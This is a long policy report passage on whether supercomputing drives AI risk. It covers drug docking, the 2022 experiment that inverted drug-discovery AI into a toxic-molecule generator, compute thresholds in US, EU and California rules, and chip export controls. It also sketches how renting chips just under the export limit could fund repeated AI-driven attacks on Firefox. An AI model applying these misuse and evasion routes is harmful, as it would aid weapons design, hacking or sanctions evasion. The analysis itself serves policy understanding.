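| Smaller docking search | 235 million | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity to a known inhibitor | 1.37 billion | 48 | 21 |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because each group set its own threshold for success. Rossetti's two surviving compounds both came from the search in which a neural network predicted most of the scores, so only a small share of the catalogue needed docking. Eight compounds are too few to prove this method is better, but the full docking search shows no advantage here.

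Unreliable scores are a bigger problem than slow computing. A machine a thousand times faster than Summit would have produced the same list in just over a minute, with the same errors. Rossetti's team drew on two docking runs that screened the same catalogue against slightly different shapes of the enzyme, and only 12 compounds were in the top thousand of both. Rogers and colleagues compared predictions from the program used on Summit with laboratory images of molecules attached to the enzyme. The program typically misplaced the molecules by 6.6 ångströms, several times the distance between neighbouring atoms. Newer programs reduce the error to between 2 and 3 ångströms.

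But searching a larger catalogue does seem to help. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, from March 2026, compares searches of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against a different protein. The larger search found stronger compounds, though the laboratory tested only 34 compounds from the smaller one. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, suppliers now list nearly 100 billion molecules and could make more than 4 trillion on demand. Summit would need two months to dock the first set and nearly seven years to dock the second.

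A zettascale machine could shorten those searches, but so could docking fewer molecules. The ChemSTEP paper puts the greatest possible saving from choosing molecules intelligently at 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold or more. The lower figure would cut Summit's seven years to six hours. Neural networks that predict scores already provide part of this saving. Argonne National Laboratory's *Using molecular deep learning models on Aurora to accelerate drug discovery* reports a rate of 22 billion molecules an hour, more than 300 times Summit's docking rate. That rate is for predicting properties, not for full docking calculations, so a researcher would still want to check the best molecules more carefully.

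### The 2022 misuse test

The company in the second search, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, normally uses AI to look for medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked it to discuss how others might misuse such technology, and its scientists tried the idea on their own software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that the search produced some 40,000 candidate molecules. *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (Tech Brew, 2022) also reports that it took under six hours.

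Summit could score 40,000 compounds in about two seconds. The company managed without such a machine because its software used a trained generative model instead of working through a catalogue. The model proposes new molecules that resemble good answers, so a much larger share of them pass the test. Suppose that one catalogue compound in a million would pass, compared with one in ten of the model's suggestions. Finding 40,000 that pass would then require scoring 40 billion compounds from the catalogue, which would take Summit 24 days, but only 400,000 from the model. In the formula work = N × c / s, the model raises s by a factor of 100,000. These rates are invented, but they show how a small computer can replace a large one. Someone has already paid to train the model, as with a language model that searches for software flaws.

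Fabio Urbina, who ran the test, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". This is concerning because many companies and universities have similar software. It also means the list probably has the same weaknesses as any early list of possible medicines. Urbina told Chemistry World that the predictions would include some false positives. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the work a thought experiment that became a "computational proof". The work proves that the software can produce such a list, but not that the molecules would behave as predicted.

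### From a list to a drug or a weapon

Chemists have to make a molecule before they can test it, and one designed on a computer may be difficult or impossible to make. The Summit team avoided much of this problem by searching a catalogue of compounds that a supplier already knew how to make. A generative model can propose molecules that nobody knows how to make, unless its designers restrict it to ones that can be made.

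Drug developers then have years of work left. Glaser's slides show a typical timeline of 12 to 15 years from choosing a target to approval, with about two years for the first screening stage. Completing that stage instantly would shorten the whole process by 13 to 17 percent. Rossetti's team had to test another 270 variants of its two weak inhibitors to find one about 60 times stronger. That compound stopped the virus from multiplying in cultured cells, but the team presented it only as a starting point for medicinal chemists. Pfizer's Paxlovid, the pill that US regulators authorised, came from an inhibitor that chemists had developed against an earlier coronavirus.

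An attacker can skip clinical trials but still has to do the laboratory work. Making and handling a highly toxic substance takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments often control, and the work could easily kill the people doing it. Chemical weapons existed long before computers could design molecules, so a shortage of candidates has not been the main obstacle. The 2022 test removed a step that was already one of the easier ones, at least for a group content with a known poison.

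### What biological design models take to train

Most models that design proteins, small molecules or genetic sequences take little compute to train by the standards of large language models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general language models. Where estimates exist, training took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak could do the smallest job in four minutes and the largest in 80 years. Splitting the largest job across many rented H100s would cost about $1.9 million. Epoch puts the cost of a run that size in the high millions of dollars, which may include more than the final computation.

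El Capitan could do the largest run in about 17 hours at its HPL-MxP speed, and training GPT-6 Astra took 940 times as many operations. A rule that applies only above a very high number of training operations would therefore miss nearly all specialised biological models.

Universities produced most of the models whose origin Epoch could identify, and the United States and China together accounted for a majority. Companies produced a larger share of the 72 models that Epoch considered notable. The count excludes models that pharmaceutical companies have not disclosed, so industry's share may be larger than the count shows. About a fifth of the models were adapted from an existing one, which usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Developers had published the weights of 23 percent of the models. Documented safeguards existed for 1.4 percent of the specialised models,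 compared with 95 percent of leading language models.

Training runs are growing, but Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that growth had slowed in the early 2020s. Since then, the computing used to train the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, has grown about 3.7-fold each year. For models with narrower tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, it has grown 2.2-fold each year. Both estimates are uncertain because few developers publish enough detail about their models.

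Better methods also reduce the need for hardware. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the open-source model Boltz-1 roughly matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 with a quarter of the training compute. Boltz-1 came out only six months after AlphaFold 3.

Epoch concludes that data, rather than computing, is the main limit on these models, and that computing may matter even less for misuse. The most widely used training set is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures determined by experiment. Laboratory work is therefore a limit, because scientists need it both to produce the training data and to test what the models propose.

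### Could more computing loosen the laboratory limit?

There is a good argument that larger computer searches could make laboratory testing more productive. According to Glaser, high-throughput laboratory tests can handle at most about 10,000 compounds, so choosing the right ones is valuable. Rossetti's team tested 243 compounds for each one that held up, while the search for relatives of a known inhibitor needed only 2.3. If larger models and catalogues made every search as successful as the second, a laboratory could get about a hundred times as many results as Rossetti's team did from the same number of tests. The cannabinoid study suggests that larger searches give laboratories better candidates.

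AI agents could also make scarce skills less of a constraint. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, explains that users of advanced biological tools must choose the right ones, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. An agent can help with all of this without any advance in biology. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) likewise reports that coding agents had made computational biology easier to enter by the spring, although the biological tools had improved only gradually.

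However, these gains depend on earlier laboratory work. The search for relatives succeeded because the COVID Moonshot had measured about a thousand compounds and produced some 500 images of molecules attached to the enzyme. For a protein that nobody has studied, there may be no good molecule to start from and little data to train on. Agents that operate software also don't speed up chemical reactions or cell growth.

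Better predictions would save far more time than faster computing. A project with six rounds, each with one day of computing and 60 days of synthesis and testing, would take 366 days. Making the computing a thousand times faster would save less than six days, while improving the predictions enough to remove four rounds would save 244. More computing will therefore reduce laboratory work only where it makes predictions more accurate, and the evidence that it does so is strongest for well-studied proteins.

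In a useful experiment, one laboratory would test several hundred candidates from each of a small, a large and a very large search targeting the same protein. The cannabinoid study came close, but its smaller group had too few compounds. Until someone runs this experiment on several poorly studied proteins, it is reasonable to expect large computers to help groups with well-equipped laboratories much more than groups without them.

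Governments can also control physical materials more easily than small computing jobs. Teran reports on the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States that would require DNA synthesis companies to screen customers' orders. This screening works the same way whether the customer designed the sequence on Aurora or on a laptop.

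## US rules that define a supercomputer by its speed

The United States has tried to control computing by requiring a licence or a report for computers above a set speed. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set one such threshold in its export rules for China. A year later President Biden's executive order on AI set another for computing clusters inside the United States.

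### The 2022 limit of 100 petaflop/s

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak speed of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter needs a licence to supply certain listed goods if it knows they will go into such a machine in China. The requirement covers operation, maintenance and repair as well as construction, and extends to many foreign products made with American technology. BIS presumes it will refuse the licence, except for some users whose headquarters are in the United States or certain allied countries. The usual exemption for spare parts does not apply.

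BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. In the same document, BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the Shenzhen centre that now runs LineShine.

The volume limit probably serves to separate one tightly coupled machine from a collection of computers with the same owner. Without it, a cloud company's ordinary servers across a country could together cross the speed threshold. A note to the definition on the BIS website equates the volume with 400 racks, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, on 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include adjacent floors and the gaps between racks. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a BIS revision that also answers public comments, adds that computers linked over the internet across long distances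 are not supercomputers, which would have excluded Folding@home at any speed.

El Capitan's official peak is 28 times the limit and that of China's LineShine is 27 times, so the rule did not keep China below the limit. About 400 of El Capitan's nodes or 830 of LineShine's would reach it, less than 4 percent of either machine.

Read literally, the definition excludes a fast machine if it is spread over enough space. Builders could keep a machine with LineShine's peak speed under 100 petaflop/s in every 41,600 cubic feet by spreading it over 28 such spaces, or about 180,000 square feet of floor. A signal would still cross the building in about a microsecond. BIS could respond by adding the owner to the Entity List, which does not depend on the machine's speed.

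The 32-bit limit matters for AI chips because some, such as NVIDIA's B300, have very little 64-bit hardware. Reaching 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic takes about 1,700 H100s but would take 77,000 B300s. A B300 does about 75 teraflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so about 2,700 of them reach the 32-bit limit.

Companies complained that the limit was too easy to reach and hard to apply. One told BIS that the rule could block the sale of an ordinary laptop if someone used it with a supercomputer. Another pointed out that a Chinese owner could buy a machine below the limit and secretly upgrade it later. BIS replied that it expected exporters to examine the information they receive in normal business, not to get a signed statement from every computer user in China. That is a reasonable burden for a seller, but the seller won't learn of a secret upgrade unless someone discloses it.

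BIS expected the supercomputer and chip-factory provisions to produce five extra licence applications a year, against 1,600 for the accompanying controls on chips. This suggests that the chip controls would affect far more ordinary trade, but the forecast is a poor measure of how many sales the supercomputer rule prevented, since few companies apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

Those controls measured speed differently. BIS multiplied a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation and set the limit at 4,800. A chip reached it with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones, so a designer could not avoid the limit by quoting speed at a different precision. The rule covered only chips that also had a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100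 chip with the same arithmetic speed but a slower connection. BIS dropped the connection test in 2023.

### Why earlier limits kept rising

The US government had limited exports of fast computers for decades before 2022, and it repeatedly raised the speed at which the limits applied. In the 1990s it measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Exports above the speed limit to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia needed a licence, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea could get almost nothing.

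*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, counts seven changes to the limit between 1993 and 2002, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. The 1996 figures below come from GAO's 1998 report of the same name, and the August 2000 figure comes from a later one.

| Date | Limit, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1993 | about 200, implied by the thousandfold rise |
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 |
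| January 1996 | 2,000 for most exports |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Late 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers were catching up with the limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. That was three to six times the 1996 limit. American manufacturers argued that if foreign rivals sold similar machines, the controls would only cost the United States business.

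Officials sometimes accepted this argument with little evidence. To justify the 2002 increase, the government told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers with about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO asked them, only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, officials explained, "industry had made its case informally". GAO also found little analysis of what a foreign military could do with the faster machines, and noted that the United States could not monitor the use of many of its computers in China.

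The forecast was premature but not absurd, since within two years 16 to 32 new desktops together had the same nominal speed. The State Department argued that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively because countries could link small ones together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a linked cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer. Which department was right depends on the work. A cluster of PCs tests encryption keys just as well as a single fast computer, but in 2001 it would have done badly at a weapons simulation whose parts constantly exchange data.

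In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, which it considered the most meaningful guide to a machine's value for national security. The Federal Register notice *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials had also considered counting processors or including the speed of memory and networks. They rejected these options because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed more confidential data from manufacturers. Memory speed would have better indicated how a machine performs on many simulations, as the gap between HPL and HPCG scores shows, but a limit has to use figures that an exporter can obtain.

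The new formula gave extra weight to vector processors, and 190,000 MTOPS became the equivalent of 2.5 teraflop/s for an ordinary processor. One H100 is about 24 times as fast. The limit rose again in 2012 and 2016 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012; *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

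As of August 2026, almost four years after the rule took effect, BIS had not changed the figures in its 2022 definition. The older policy lifted controls on computers once they became common, while the current one is meant to hold China below a fixed level. As chips improve, the same definition covers smaller and more ordinary machines.

### The 2023 reporting threshold for AI clusters

Biden's October 2023 executive order required domestic reporting instead of restricting exports. It applied to a cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" but did not specify their bit length, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on the precision, as this table of peak speeds without sparsity shows.

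| Arithmetic | H100s needed | Rubin GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 2,900 |

In August 2024 the largest site known to Epoch AI had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. El Capitan falls just short even in 8-bit arithmetic, at 8.7 × 10^19 operations a second. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 5,700 Rubins would need about 14 megawatts, less than half of El Capitan's power. If the order had survived, its threshold would now cover many medium-sized clusters, though it covered almost nobody in 2023.

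Companies with a qualifying cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security measures for model weights and safety test results. The Commerce Department began requiring this information in early 2024 under the Defense Production Act, but it did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many clusters qualified.

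In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reporting and a clearer definition of a supercomputer. When calculating a machine's speed, companies would have excluded the operations that a chip skips through sparsity, and the network threshold would have risen to 300 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

### Limits on a model's total training operations

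The 2023 order also set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for models. A limit on total operations like this one applies to the developer of a model, however long training takes, while a limit on speed applies to the owner of a machine as soon as the machine can run a large job.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Developers of models above that threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish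 their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The table assumes that chips run at 40 percent of peak. The costs use October's rental price for H100s and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Training operations | Rule | Time at a peak of 10^20 a second | Cost on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, mainly biological sequences | 2023 order, revoked | 42 minutes | $190,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2.9 days | $19 million |
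| 10^26 | 2023 order, revoked; California | 29 days | $190 million |

Training GPT-6 Astra took 94 times as many operations as the European threshold and about nine times as many as California's. A cluster a hundred times slower than 10^20 operations a second would still reach the European threshold within ten months. The opposite case matters more for security. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second could spend a year searching for software flaws and do more operations than GPT-6 Astra's training took. It would not trigger any training threshold, because it would not be training a model.

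The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which usually take far less computing to train than chatbots. It was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took just over 10^24 operations, well above the biological threshold but about a hundred times below the general one. Most specialised biological models would still have fallen below the lower threshold. The order would also not have covered a general model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it had learned some biology.

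### The rules in force in December 2026

American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. On 31 May BIS confirmed that they also need one to sell to a buyer in another country whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disagreed about whether the rules had previously allowed such sales without a licence. Tech Times reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. BIS can still approve sales that need a licence, and in January 2026 it began considering applications for some less powerful chips, including NVIDIA's H200, case by case.

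Chinese companies could also avoid the chip controls by renting computers abroad. A commenter raised this problem after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. A new rule to address it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical chip shipments.

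Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how it works. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which again multiplies trillions of operations a second by their length in bits. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

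12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Only about 86 Rubins would reach the same limit. In 8-bit arithmetic, the limit equals 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second, or 1/67 of the threshold in Biden's order. At October's prices, 760 H100s would cost about $1.5 million a month. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak for a year, they would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold for a model.

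The rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance work as one system. It also covers a data centre that changes customers after buying the chips. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences to receive advanced chips, but qualifying companies based in the United States are exempt.

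A cloud provider now has a strong reason to find out who owns its larger customers, but a general duty to identify foreign customers would go further. Access Partnership's *US Department of Commerce issues Proposed Rulemaking on Cybersecurity and AI* (2024) describes a January 2024 proposal to stop foreign hackers from abusing American cloud services, with particular attention to the training of large AI models. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) responded on behalf of internet companies, most of them small or medium-sized, for which such checks would be relatively expensive. The plan was still a proposal when the Biden administration ended, and the November changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not include a general customer check.

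That list also doesn't include a requirement for chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed one. A location check could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to China, but not that a Chinese company was using it remotely.

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan to license chip exports worldwide, including its control on model weights. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the plan included export controls on models above a computing threshold. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan.

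### How well thresholds identify danger

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that training thresholds were shortsighted because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The simplest version of this objection concerns numerical precision. Precision is a serious problem for the order's cluster threshold, which takes between 2,900 and 101,000 chips to reach depending on the precision used, but multiplying the operation rate by the bit length of the numbers removes most of this variation. Precision affects training totals less, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can halve the time and cost of a training run but leaves the number of operations about the same.

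Better algorithms are harder to deal with. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 needs only 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold, yet its benchmark scores rivalled those of leading closed models.

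Lowering the threshold to catch such models would also bring in many harmless ones as computing gets cheaper. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. These procedures help only if officials act faster than the technology changes, and the history of MTOPS suggests they may not.

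Spreading machines across sites makes it easier to avoid a limit on speed than a limit on total operations. Under Biden's order, a company could have trained a model across ten sites, each with a capacity just below 10^20 operations a second, without reporting any of them as a large cluster. It would still have had to report the model if training took more than 10^26 operations. In volunteer networks, it is hard to decide who must report because participants come and go and may not know one another. This matters little so far because Covenant-72B, the largest such run reported by March 2026, used about a twentieth of the European threshold.

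The most damaging objection is that using a trained model takes little computing. GLM-5.3's thousand-dollar attacks on Firefox each took roughly 400 H100-hours, or at most about 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the European threshold. A Chinese customer could rent 750 H100s in one data centre, just below the November limit, and get 18,000 H100-hours a day, enough for 45 such attacks. Because the attacks are independent, the customer could run more by renting from several unlinked data centres. None of the thresholds described here covers someone who downloads the model and runs it on a few privately owned chips.

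Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that governments should use training compute to decide which models deserve closer examination, not which are dangerous. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a regulator can compare it with the number of chips and the electricity they used. Small developers avoid the paperwork. The companies with the most computing power tend to reach new abilities first, so the filter also gives governments some warning.

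That is a good defence of the European and Californian rules. An unnecessary safety test costs little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A missed model is a bigger problem because it never reaches the second stage. Regulators therefore also need to test smaller models that show unusual skill at hacking or biology, and to do so before a developer publishes the weights, because they cannot recall the copies afterwards.

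The defence is weaker for the 2022 supercomputer rule, because crossing the limit nearly settles the case when BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence. BIS can still change the limit for remote access, and it is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.
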